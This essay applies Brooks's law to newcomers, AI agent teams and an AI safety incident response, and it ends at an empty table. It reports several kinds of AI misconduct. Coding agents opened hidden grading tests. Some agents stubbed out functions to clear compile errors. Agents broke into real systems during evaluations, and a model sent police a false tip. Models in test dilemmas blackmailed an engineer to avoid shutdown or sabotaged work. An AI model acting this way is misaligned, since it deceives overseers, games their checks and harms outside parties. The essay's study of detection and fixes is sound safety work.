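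These figures are evidence against the idea that a strong programmer can skip the learning period. They don't show that experience is useless, because managers may give experienced people harder tasks, which produce fewer changes, and the study didn't measure how valuable each change was.

*Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, by Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, reports on interviews with 18 newcomers to projects at IBM, most of them experienced developers. The newcomers learned unfamiliar programming languages and libraries without much difficulty, and they could usually do their tasks without fully understanding the field. Learning how particular components worked in detail slowed them down. Most of their tasks depended on this knowledge, but it was often the least documented part of the project, so they had to ask colleagues, search for examples and proceed by trial and error.

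Each team also had its own procedures. One newcomer found that even within a single project, the testing tools and the person who reviewed her code depended on which part of the system she was changing. Some newcomers waited between a week and two months for working development tools because of missing permissions, outdated instructions or faulty configurations. Being skilled doesn't shorten the wait for permissions, but a manager who expects to add people can arrange access in advance.

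An earlier case study, *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (Sim and Holt, 1998), found similar problems in interviews with four "software immigrants", developers who had recently joined a team at a large company. According to a summary in Mehrotra and Berry's *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, administrative problems and trouble with the working environment were a major frustration. Mentoring worked well but was inefficient. Four interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but the IBM study found the same obstacles twelve years later.

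*LACY* (Kara, İsmail and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than a year of work with Beko, a home appliance manufacturer. In interviews, Beko's senior developers reported spending 10 to 20 hours on each new hire, and new hires typically needed guidance for about two months. Two recruits would therefore take up to 40 hours of a veteran's time, or about a quarter of a working month. This supports McConnell's view that Brooks overestimated how much time veterans lose. However, the developers also complained that unplanned questions broke up their working day, which a total of hours may not capture.

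Newcomers' own learning takes time too, so late additions are not necessarily much faster than Brooks thought. Suppose the two recruits in Brooks's example take only a quarter of a month of one veteran's time but contribute nothing for two months. Without repartitioning, the team finishes at about month 4.65. Under Brooks's assumption that training occupies one veteran for a full month, after which the recruits start contributing, it finishes at month 4.4. The longer wait delays the team by more than the shorter teaching time saves, so prior knowledge helps mainly by letting newcomers start sooner.

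Managers can also use newcomers who don't yet know the field. Mehrotra and Berry surveyed software managers, who thought that such ignorance helps with tasks like writing tests from the specification, identifying security risks and reviewing user manuals. An outsider may question things that an expert takes for granted. When Mehrotra and Berry compared the managers' list with 14 of the IBM interviews, they found "very marginal support" for starting newcomers on such tasks. Reading documentation fitted their theory best, but it doesn't bring the project any closer to completion. Writing tests and looking for security risks would be more useful on a late project, but few or none of the interviews covered them.

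### Joining an established team

People can also become familiar with each other on earlier projects. *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) examined teams at an Indian software services firm, where team membership often changed between projects. It measured familiarity as the average number of times each member had worked with every other member. Teams with higher familiarity performed better. So did teams whose members had spent more years in their roles, but years at the firm had no consistent relationship with performance.

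On this measure, a team's familiarity falls quickly when strangers join. If five people have all worked together four times, their average is 4. Adding two people who have never worked with them or with each other reduces it to 1.9. Two recruits who had been on the same four projects would leave it at 4.

The firm may have kept successful teams together, in which case good performance would lead to familiarity as well as result from it. The study also compares whole projects, not teams before and after a late addition. Still, the contrast between familiarity and years at the firm is useful to a manager choosing recruits. A colleague with ten years in another department may be no better prepared than someone who has just finished a project with the team.

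Where people worked together also seems to matter. Bradley Staats, one of the three researchers, examined all the software projects that a large Indian firm completed over three years. In *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, he found that familiarity gained in the same location helped performance significantly more than familiarity gained at a distance. But when Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 411 developers newly hired at Microsoft, they found mixed opinions on whether knowing the team shortened ramp-up, although respondents generally thought that knowing the tools and procedures did.

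Experienced recruits can cause a different problem, because they may prefer ways of working they have seen elsewhere. Stutzke's advice that late joiners follow the existing process guards against this. If the team adopts a new process, the veterans have to learn it too. Suppose a better method of reviewing code takes each person two days to learn and then saves 5 percent of their time. Each person needs 40 working days to recover the two days, whatever the size of the team, so a team with six weeks (30 working days) left should keep its old method.

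Berkun makes a partly opposing argument. If a project is late because the team is inexperienced or has poor practices, he recommends adding a few experienced people and telling the rest of the team to follow them. Each recruit would then contribute more than one person's work, because the existing staff would also become more productive. He adds that some skills can be taught quickly.

The better advice depends on how much time remains and whether the process is causing the delay. If a team loses a fifth of its time to a broken procedure, a fix that takes two days to learn recovers that time in ten working days. Newcomers are badly placed to judge the process in their first week, since a procedure that looks pointless may exist for reasons nobody has written down. A manager could reconcile the two views by having recruits follow the existing process unless the veterans agree that a particular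 part of it is causing the delay.

### First contributions and readiness for urgent work

A manager who adds people to a late project needs to know when they can work on it without close supervision. Companies often track the time to a newcomer's first contribution because it is easy to measure. *EngThrive* reports that at Microsoft, a trivial first task cut this time by 30 percent and an AI onboarding tool cut it by 65 percent.

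Microsoft aims for newcomers to make their first contribution within seven days, and even fixing a typo counts. So a first contribution shows that a newcomer can get a change through the team's system, but not that they could find the cause of an urgent fault.

In the IBM interviews, one newcomer fixed a bug by the end of his first day, and another fixed one in his first week despite never having used the programming language or the development tools. But the newcomers considered themselves fully integrated only after they had been through most phases of the development process and made a significant change to the project. After two months, a third newcomer received a critical task and had no idea how to complete it or how long it would take.

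For each product group, Rastogi and colleagues compared how long new hires took to make their first check-in with how much longer they then took to match existing employees. The correlations were mostly weak, and most were negative, so people who made an early first check-in tended, if anything, to need slightly longer afterwards. Helping new hires contribute sooner may therefore shorten the time to their first check-in without speeding up the rest of their learning.

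These saved days can be a small part of the time a newcomer takes to become fully productive. Suppose a newcomer normally makes a first contribution after 20 working days and reaches full productivity after six months, or about 125 working days. Cutting the time to first contribution by 65 percent would save 13 days. If the later learning took as long as before, the newcomer would reach full productivity only about a tenth sooner.

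The hires who started with an easy task also submitted 23 percent more changes over a year. This suggests a lasting benefit, but it doesn't establish that an easy first task helps with urgent work. Most late projects have less than a year left, and the number of changes doesn't show how important they were. *EngThrive* warns against treating that number as a measure of value delivered.

The number of files a newcomer changes is a somewhat better sign of readiness, since a change that affects several files usually requires understanding how they fit together. At Microsoft, newcomers matched the veterans first in number of check-ins, then in lines changed and finally in files changed. The company kept the actual times confidential, but on a scale where the slowest group's median time to match the veterans in files changed is 100, the groups' medians were 32 to 45 for check-ins and 68 to 100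 for files changed.

Newcomers can be ready to help before they know the whole system. One of the IBM newcomers estimated that he knew about 5 percent of the product, but he knew how it worked overall and where to look to fix a bug. A manager could test for this by giving a recruit a fault that the team has already solved and seeing whether they can locate it. For urgent work, this would be a more relevant test than the date of their first contribution.

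Newcomers who aren't ready can hinder a team under pressure. Dagenais and colleagues recommend starting most newcomers on real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a simple feature. But when the team is in a critical phase, they suggest a small project outside its main work. That protects the veterans, but the newcomers contribute nothing toward meeting the deadline while they learn.

### Projects that moved to another laboratory

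Reading good documentation before joining a project may not be enough to prepare newcomers. Brooks saw about half a dozen projects moved between laboratories at different sites of the same company, and none of the moves succeeded. Each time, the new team in effect started over, even though it had good documentation, some well-advanced designs and some of the people from the old team.

Brooks blamed the loss of "fusion", the bond that makes a group of people work as a team. His cases also fit the simpler explanation that the documents left out much of what the old team knew. For example, one newcomer in the IBM interviews had attended meetings about the system's architecture early on and could watch recordings of them afterwards. He eventually had many questions that the recordings didn't answer, but by then the people who could have answered them had moved to another project.

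Old teams don't always cooperate, either. Mehrotra and Berry describe another IBM participant, a team leader whose group was supposed to take over a project from a team that didn't want to give it up. The old team made rude comments, supplied outdated documentation and took a long time to answer emails. In a case like this, newcomers may fail to learn the project even though its veterans still work for the same company.

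Half a dozen moves that one manager remembers are not strong evidence, and the new teams may have started over because they preferred their own designs. Moving a project is also more drastic than adding people to it, because people added late can still ask the veterans what the documents leave out. Brooks's cases are therefore evidence against relying on documents instead of veterans, but not against adding pre-trained newcomers to a team that stays together. They are more relevant when recruits greatly outnumber the veterans, because a few people then have to teach the project to a largely new team.

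Brooks adds that companies can successfully move a mission, meaning a laboratory's responsibility for a kind of work, but not a project. This fits the distinction between kinds of knowledge, because a laboratory that takes on a new mission can use its general skill and knowledge of the field from the start and learn about its own projects as it goes.

### Learning before the emergency

People can acquire general skill long before anyone knows what the next urgent project will be. They can also study a field in advance if someone can predict which one will matter. Familiarity with colleagues doesn't depend on the subject. People at the Indian firm gained it on earlier projects, so an organisation can build it by having likely recruits work with the team on another project first, preferably in the same place. The organisation only needs to know roughly who would work with whom.

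Knowledge of a project is harder to prepare. Likely recruits can learn an existing system before anything goes wrong, but somebody has to choose which system they learn and keep their knowledge up to date. At Beko, only one or two people understood some critical parts of the code, and the documentation quickly became outdated. The company's IT director said that only about 20 percent of the code handles the critical business logic, and that AI can't identify that part for newcomers.

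Kara and colleagues tried to preserve this knowledge in code tours, which lead a reader through the important files with an explanation at each step. AI drafted the tours, and experts added the reasons behind the design. In a test on an old finance system of more than 30,000 lines, people who used the experts' tours scored 83 percent on a quiz, compared with 57 percent for people whose tours came from AI alone. But when experts assessed their understanding, the gap was only about two percentage points. The tours may therefore help people remember particular facts more than understand the system. Their clearer advantage for a late project is that veterans can explain the system before the project falls behind.

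Even a former member of the team needs a briefing on what the team has learned during the emergency, such as which explanations of a fault it has ruled out or which temporary repairs it has made. This information changes from day to day, and the people who can give the briefing are the ones working on the problem.

A briefing can still be much shorter than full training. Suppose one veteran spends a week briefing the two recruits in Brooks's example. With 3 person-months of repartitioning, the recruits would have to join about 1.9 months before the original team would have finished, instead of three. Repartitioning accounts for 1.5 months of that time. To reduce the repartitioning, the team would need to decide before the emergency which parts of the work the recruits would take over.

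## AI agents as the added workers

Even a short briefing takes a human recruit a week, but an AI agent can read the same documents in minutes, and a team can start fifty copies of it at once. Agents therefore remove the hiring delay and much of the ramp-up time. People still have to specify the agents' work, divide it, fit the results together and check them. Of the three kinds of added work Brooks named, agents reduce training much more than repartitioning or coordination.

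### What people still have to do

If agents work fast enough, the time people spend directing and checking them determines when the project finishes. Let *W* be the person-months the team would need to do the remaining work itself, and *S* the person-months it spends specifying and dividing that work for the agents. Let *v* be the time it takes to check a piece of work, as a share of the time it would take a person to do it. Ignoring the agents' own working time, adding them speeds up the project if

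*S* + *vW* < *W*, or *S* < (1 − *v*)*W*

In Brooks's example, three people have 9 person-months of work left at the end of month 2. Suppose they give that work to AI agents, specifying and dividing it takes them 3 person-months, and checking it takes a fifth as long as doing it. They then need 4.8 person-months and finish at month 3.6 instead of month 5. If they bring in the agents at the end of month 4, when only 3 person-months of work remain, the same preparation makes them finish slightly later than month 5. Running more copies of the agents wouldn't change either result, because the people would still have to do the same preparation and checking.

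*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer at Itaú Unibanco, a Brazilian bank, who used four AI agents to build a digital signature service. The bank had planned the project for four people over six sprints, or short work periods, but the engineer finished in three sprints of three weeks each. The engineer accepted 90 percent of the agents' code without structural changes.

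The first sprint produced only 79 of the project's 890 complexity points, the bank's measure of output, because much of the time went into setting up the project and writing specifications. The engineer reused those specifications later, and the hours per point fell from 1.71 to 0.31. Part of that fall came from a shift toward tasks that earn more points per hour under the bank's scoring system.

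Like human newcomers, the agents didn't know the undocumented behaviour of the bank's older systems. This caused rework more often than anything else, and the engineer, who had four years' experience with those systems, had to catch the mistakes. Individual pieces of work took 15 to 20 days to complete throughout the project, even as output rose. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute this to sign-offs, fixed testing periods and handovers, which faster coding doesn't shorten. This is one project, and a researcher who took part in it collected the data, but it suggests that little of the remaining delay comes from writing code.

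### Teams of agents and single agents

Agents can also get in each other's way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four team structures:

- independent agents, whose answers the system joins together without comparing them
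- a centralised team, in which a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results
- a decentralised team, in which every agent exchanges messages with every other
- a hybrid team, with a coordinator and some direct messages between agents

An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the results for each task. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate. In financial analysis, for example, the best team raised success from 35 to 63 percent, an increase of 81 percent.

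| Task | Single agent's success | Best reported change with a team | Worst reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks divided naturally. One agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Making an object in the video game Minecraft might take three steps in a fixed order: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did anything necessary. The team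 of independent agents, which had no check on its work, did worst of the four teams on every task except the command-line ones.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues treat this threshold as a practical rule for deciding whether to use a team, not a universal law. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94 percent of the cases they checked, which covered software faults and command-line tasks. The most capable models in the study date from 2025. If the rule still holds and newer models pass the threshold on more tasks, fewer tasks now benefit from a team.

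However, every team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member could do less. This makes the comparison fair, but it measures how often agents succeed with a fixed amount of computing, not how soon they finish. A manager with a deadline would normally add computing power along with agents. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* similarly reports that the apparent advantage of agent teams comes largely from using more computing power, with some exceptions. That is a good reason not to use a team when money is limited, but a weaker one when time is limited and the team's answers are as good.

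Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller loss for software faults, so the size of the loss probably depends a good deal on how agents divide a task and what they tell each other.

### What coding agents tell each other

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded the messages and file use of teams of up to sixteen coding agents in 1,902 runs. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, each agent received part of the specification for a single function, and the team had to put the parts together. In the other, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation.

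The task largely determined which agents talked to each other. In teams of eight, an agent working on the shared specification had repeated exchanges with 5.5 of the other seven on average, close to Brooks's assumption that everyone coordinates with everyone else. An agent working on the chain of steps had repeated exchanges with only three.

On the shared specification, teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6, 29 and 71 messages. Between two and eight agents, messages grew about twelvefold while the number of pairs grew 28-fold, so the average pair exchanged fewer messages. Much of the growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time, usually early in the run. A team makes these introductions only once, so they resemble training more than the weekly coordination that Brooks worried about.

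On a chain of sixteen steps, teams of eight and sixteen agents each sent about 47 messages per run. The larger teams mostly sent messages to everyone at once instead of to one colleague. Destefanis and Aste conclude that the messaging overhead of further growth falls to zero, but they count a message to fifteen colleagues as one message. If every recipient reads each message, the number of messages read per run rises from about 120 in a team of eight to about 520 in a team of sixteen. Agents read quickly, so the extra reading may take little time, but it still adds work.

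Shared files can replace some of this traffic, because an agent writes a file once and many others can read it. On the shared specification, teams of eight agents produced about 42 percent less text when the researchers required them to coordinate through files. On the chain, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same requirement led them to produce about 10 percent more text.

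Adding agents that had nothing to do made coordination worse. The shared specification had only four parts, so four agents in a team of eight received none. Those four sent 62 percent of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator didn't reliably improve success, and the others didn't route their messages through it.

Dividing the work too finely caused the clearest failure. Teams of two and four completed an eight-step invoice calculation in nine runs out of ten, while teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. The specification told the agent calculating tax to pass on an unrounded figure and the agent formatting the invoice to round once at the end. An agent that owned both steps could reconcile these instructions, but when the steps belonged to two agents, they discussed rounding in every run and never settled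 it.

This is a small example of the danger of repartitioning, since doubling the team created a new boundary in the middle of a decision. Finer division doesn't always fail, though. Teams of sixteen also had one step per agent on the sixteen-step chain, and they completed it in all twenty runs. The result depended on whether a boundary separated two instructions that someone had to consider together, and a manager may not discover such a boundary until the parts fail to fit.

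Automatic tests can find such failures, but agents may try to exploit the tests. In 234 of the original runs, agents opened the hidden tests used for grading. Destefanis and Aste then moved the tests and left placeholder files in their place. In 80 percent of 244 further runs, at least one agent opened the placeholder for the tests without being asked. The researchers' main conclusions held when they excluded the affected runs, but passing a test is weaker evidence of correct work if the agents could read the test beforehand.

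### Why the cheapest agent is not in the fastest team

A third experiment seems to give an ideal number of agents. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system, and counted the tokens (fragments of text) that the agents read and wrote. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew, were lowest at about eight agents for most of the applications, and then rose.

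The total number of tokens rose throughout, so the work never became cheaper. The average per agent falls whenever the total grows more slowly than the team. In a hypothetical case where four agents use 400,000 tokens and eight use 640,000, the average falls from 100,000 to 80,000 even though the same application uses 60 percent more tokens.

The lowest average number of tokens per agent also does not show which team was fastest. It would only if all the agents worked at the same time and speed, never waited for each other, and produced equally good software whatever the size of the team. The agents in this experiment had roles such as product manager, architect and engineer, and an engineer may have to wait for the architect's design. An agent that spends most of its time waiting uses few tokens, which lowers the average.

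Wu and colleagues did measure time and quality, but in a separate comparison that didn't vary team size. They organised agents around a coordinator, an arrangement they named after Brooks's surgical team, and compared it with two existing systems on five applications. The coordinated team completed 86 percent of the required functions in an average of 215 seconds, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed 82 percent in 160 seconds. In the comparison with MetaGPT, a system of agents with fixed roles, the coordinated team completed 84 percent in 136 seconds, while MetaGPT completed 51 percent in 24 seconds. The first comparison gives little reason to expect that adding specialist agents saves time, and neither shows whether four, eight or sixteen agents would finish soonest.

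### The integration burden on colleagues

When everyone on a team has agents, the hard part can become coordinating the people. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that agents increase each person's output, which gives colleagues more work to integrate. Adding a person therefore burdens the team more than it did before, and the optimal team size falls.

The title refers to decisions that an agent can't infer from what it already knows. Liang assumes that these decisions make up a fixed share of a task and that a person has to make them. People also have to check the agents' output and correct its errors. If the time spent deciding, checking and correcting is proportional to the size of the task, a better agent reduces the human work per task, but a task twice as large still needs twice as much human work.

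For a team of *n* people, Liang gives the time to completion as

*T* = *cE*/*n* + *βn* + *γτn*

Here *E* is the size of the task and *c* is the human effort that each unit of it requires. The second term is ordinary coordination between people. The third is the work of integrating their output, which grows with *τ*, the factor by which agents multiply each person's output. The time is shortest when

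*n* = √(*cE*/(*β* + *γτ*))

Liang sets *E* at 5,000 and *β* at 0.5. Without AI, *c* and *τ* are both 1 and there is no separate integration burden, so the fastest team has 100 people. With agents that multiply output by ten, *c* falls to 0.1 and *γ* is 0.1, and the fastest team has 18 people. The shortest possible time falls from 100 units to 55.

Most of this reduction in team size comes from having less human work to share, not from the integration burden. If *γ* were zero and the agents still multiplied output by ten, the best team would have 32 people. The integration burden reduces it from 32 to 18. The burden has a larger effect on the schedule, which falls to 55 units with it but would fall to 32 without it.

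In the model, a team of 36 without AI finishes in 45 percent less time than a team of 18, but with the strongest agents the larger team takes 24 percent more time. If Liang is right, a manager who relies on the team sizes that worked best before AI could easily add too many people. But the model, like Brooks's curves, compares teams that were at full size from the start.

Liang chose the numbers behind all these figures, and the paper's simulations only run the model with assumed values. The assumption that integration grows with everyone's output is least plausible for modular work, where most of a colleague's code stays behind an interface. Automatic tests can reduce the checking, as Liang acknowledges, and an agent that learned during a task could leave people fewer decisions.

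The outside evidence in the paper is less direct. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. That trial measured individuals, not colleagues integrating each other's work. Data from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams, is closer to Liang's argument. The more than 10,000 developers it covered wrote more code, but their companies did not deliver software measurably faster. Integration could explain this, but so could slow approvals or poor code. Liang notes that these studies used tools from early to mid 2025, which coding agents have since surpassed. None of the studies compared teams of different sizes to find the best size.

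OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a contrary case, in which three engineers used the company's Codex agents to produce about a million lines of code in five months. They merged an average of 3.5 sets of changes per engineer per day, and the rate rose as the team grew to seven. If output per engineer rose, this contradicts Liang's model, in which output per person always falls as a team grows. If only the team's total rose, the model allows it, since seven is well below 18. OpenAI sells Codex, and a count of changes has the same weaknesses as a count of commits. Still, the added engineers joined a project already under way and didn't visibly slow it down.

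### A program that agents could copy

Agents saved far more time in rewriting an existing program. Bun is a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using agents to translate Bun's 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased version of one of the company's Claude models.

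Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down for the other agents. They tried the rules on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, so that it wouldn't influence them.

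Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to set aside, restore and erase each other's unfinished changes. The computer didn't have enough disk space to give each agent its own copy. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and later divided the work among four copies, with 16 agents on each.

The log of changes shows nearly 800,000 new lines on the first day, but Sumner writes that none of the code worked at that stage. From the third day, the agents had to clear about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling, and then make it pass its tests. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. Repairing, testing and cleaning up the code took about four fifths of the time, whereas Brooks found that testing took about half of most schedules.

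Sumner's agents had a working program to copy, which gave them much of what a specification would. Someone had already decided what the software should do and how to divide it into parts, so agents could translate different files with little discussion. Madachy's curves suggest that even people can do translation work nearly in parallel.

Bun also had tests containing about a million checks. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run on the new version unchanged. Each compiler error or failed test gave an agent a specific task and a way to tell when it had finished. The tests also reduced the checking left to Sumner, who could not have read a million new lines in 11 days. He spent most of the time watching for recurring mistakes and changing the agents' instructions to prevent them.

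Some of the work was still hard to divide. The old code was effectively one large unit, and Sumner wanted to split the new version into about a hundred packages so that it would compile faster. Many parts depended on each other in circles, so the agents had to decide where the code belonged and move it before they could fix the packages one by one.

The agents in the Bun rewrite were part of the plan from the start rather than added after the work fell behind, and nobody ran the same rewrite with fewer of them. The experiments by Kim, Destefanis, Wu and their colleagues also started every team at full size. A late project resembles the Bun rewrite only where it has something finished to copy and a reliable way to test the result. If the project is late because its requirements are undecided or its design is unsettled, the agents have nothing to translate, and people must first make the decisions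 that the old program had already settled for Sumner.

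## Which AI safety tasks could be shared out in a crisis

An AI safety crisis is a period of weeks or months in which people must understand or fix dangerous AI behaviour or capability before a deadline set by events. Some of that work would have a clear test of success, like the Bun rewrite, but some couldn't start until people had decided what went wrong. How much a developer gains by adding workers depends on which kind of work is holding up the response.

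Suppose thousands of businesses use a company's AI agent. A customer reports that the agent broke into another firm's computers when it couldn't finish its task. The company limits the agent to low-risk uses, but its customers can manage that way for only six weeks. In that time, the company has to find out why the agent did this, fix the problem, and decide whether to allow full use again.

The table divides this work into seven tasks and rates each for independence and modularity.

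| Task | Independence | Modularity | Main limit on adding people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | High | Medium | Someone must form one account from the findings |
| Running established tests | High | High | Each new version of the model needs testing again |
| Reproducing the behaviour | Low at first, then high | Medium | Someone must first build a realistic set-up |
| Patching affected software | High for separate systems | High | Someone must first find the weaknesses |
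| Finding the cause inside the model | Medium | Low | Experiments can support several explanations |
| Designing and testing a training fix | Medium | Low | Every fix changes the same model |
| Deciding on deployment | Low | Low | A few people must weigh all the evidence |

Two AI companies did most of these tasks in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during similar tests. Because these incidents happened in testing, the companies could pause the tests instead of withdrawing a product.

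### Many readers and one account

OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

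Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. An AI model searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. METR thinks a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without this help.

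The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could absorb. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators didn't have time to read much of the results. A few more investigators could have read those pages, but more AI readers would only have produced more analysis for people to read.

Someone also had to fit the findings together. During their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit they had a fuller set, so they could trace who had written and read each message and work out how the large joint projects had developed. They also discovered that a word they had taken for a phase of one project was an agent's name. A newcomer given a batch of transcripts would probably have adopted the same mistake.

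The investigators substantially revised their report after both return visits. They finished the last visit on August 16, revised the text, went through OpenAI's feedback and redactions, and published on August 26. More people reading logs would not have shortened those ten days much.

Investigations can also be divided between organisations. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, while METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour. This worked because each had a separate question to answer. But OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training and how to correct it. The six days of investigation therefore produced an account of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but left most of the work of finding a cause and a fix. The Decoder reports that METR wants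 investigations of serious incidents to examine how an AI's motives arose from its training and the conditions of its use.

### Detection comes first

A team can share out an investigation only after someone notices the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reviews cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data or otherwise exceeded its instructions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the US government agencies involved.

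On July 18, a Claude model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website had marked it as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

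The delay was 81 days, almost twice the six weeks that the company in the example has in total. People added after such a delay can't recover the lost time. One possible reason for the delay is that Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports. AI models can check every transcript as it appears, and the work is easy to divide among them. They may therefore save more time by finding a problem early than by helping to investigate it later.

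### Tests, reproductions and patches

Running established tests is the easiest task to share. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents. One concern was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. Researchers wrote twelve scenarios that provoked this and ran each one five times on each of eleven models. The 660 runs were independent, and an AI grader scored them all on the same 1-to-10 scale. Anyone with the scenarios and the scoring guide could have tested a twelfth model.

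But this test didn't exist when the incidents happened. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. A hundred newcomers repeating the old checks would have finished them quickly and might have concluded that the model was safe. The people who understand the incident have to decide what to test before others can help run the tests.

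Once a test exists, later work becomes more routine. Anthropic makes this argument for case studies of misbehaving agents, because a concrete example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change lets developers measure similar failures.

The work of reproducing the behaviour can also be partly shared out. Researchers can restart a model from a particular point in a transcript, change the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. Building a realistic set-up takes knowledge of the incident, but different people can then run different trials. Anthropic found that the model in the most serious incident still took offensive actions after researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, this model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with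 about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the newer models' results because they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

Sometimes nobody can reproduce the behaviour, however many people are available. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the model responsible for most of the activity and restricted access to it. METR's investigators couldn't question or rerun the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model may be sensible, but a company in a crisis would need to keep a secure way to study it.

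Patching software is closer to ordinary engineering. In April 2026, before the July incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to related work in security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The wider effort included reducing the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems, blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and making internal services verify each other's identity. Many of these jobs involve separate systems, and a colleague can check the result. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

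The engineers already worked for the company, so they probably needed less introduction than outsiders would have. Nobody knows how long the security staff would have taken alone, so the case doesn't prove that the transfer saved time. It does suggest that a company can put many people to work on known weaknesses. But adding people doesn't ensure that the list of weaknesses is complete. This effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran, and the July incidents happened in such evaluations.

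### Disagreement about the cause

Anthropic first described its July incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and this belief was apparently why they attacked real targets. Six weeks later, the company withdrew this explanation. It now thought the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and biased toward believing they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. It also said it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

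Anthropic's researchers reached the new account by reading the models' reasoning more thoroughly, asking the models follow-up questions, rerunning parts of the transcripts, and examining the models' internal activity. Different people can use these methods at the same time, and a newcomer who knows one of them could start soon. But combining the results doesn't automatically reveal a cause. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its explanation of its own reasoning, and they never found a single root cause.

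A second team can be useful even if it doesn't bring the answer sooner. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the same incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. If two teams separately reach the same explanation, the company has better grounds for acting on it, and if they disagree, it avoids basing a fix on an explanation that only one team accepts. The teams need little coordination until the end, because this benefit depends on their not sharing conclusions too early.

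### Why fixes resist division

Writing examples of good behaviour to train a model on looks like work that many people or AI agents could share, because each can write different examples. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the number of examples mattered less than what they taught. They were trying to stop Claude models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaging work, as the models sometimes did in fictional dilemmas.

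The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well in scenarios similar to the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell much further when the AI in the transcripts also explained the values behind its choices. The researchers then tried a very different kind of example, in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice.

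| Training examples | Size, in millions of tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
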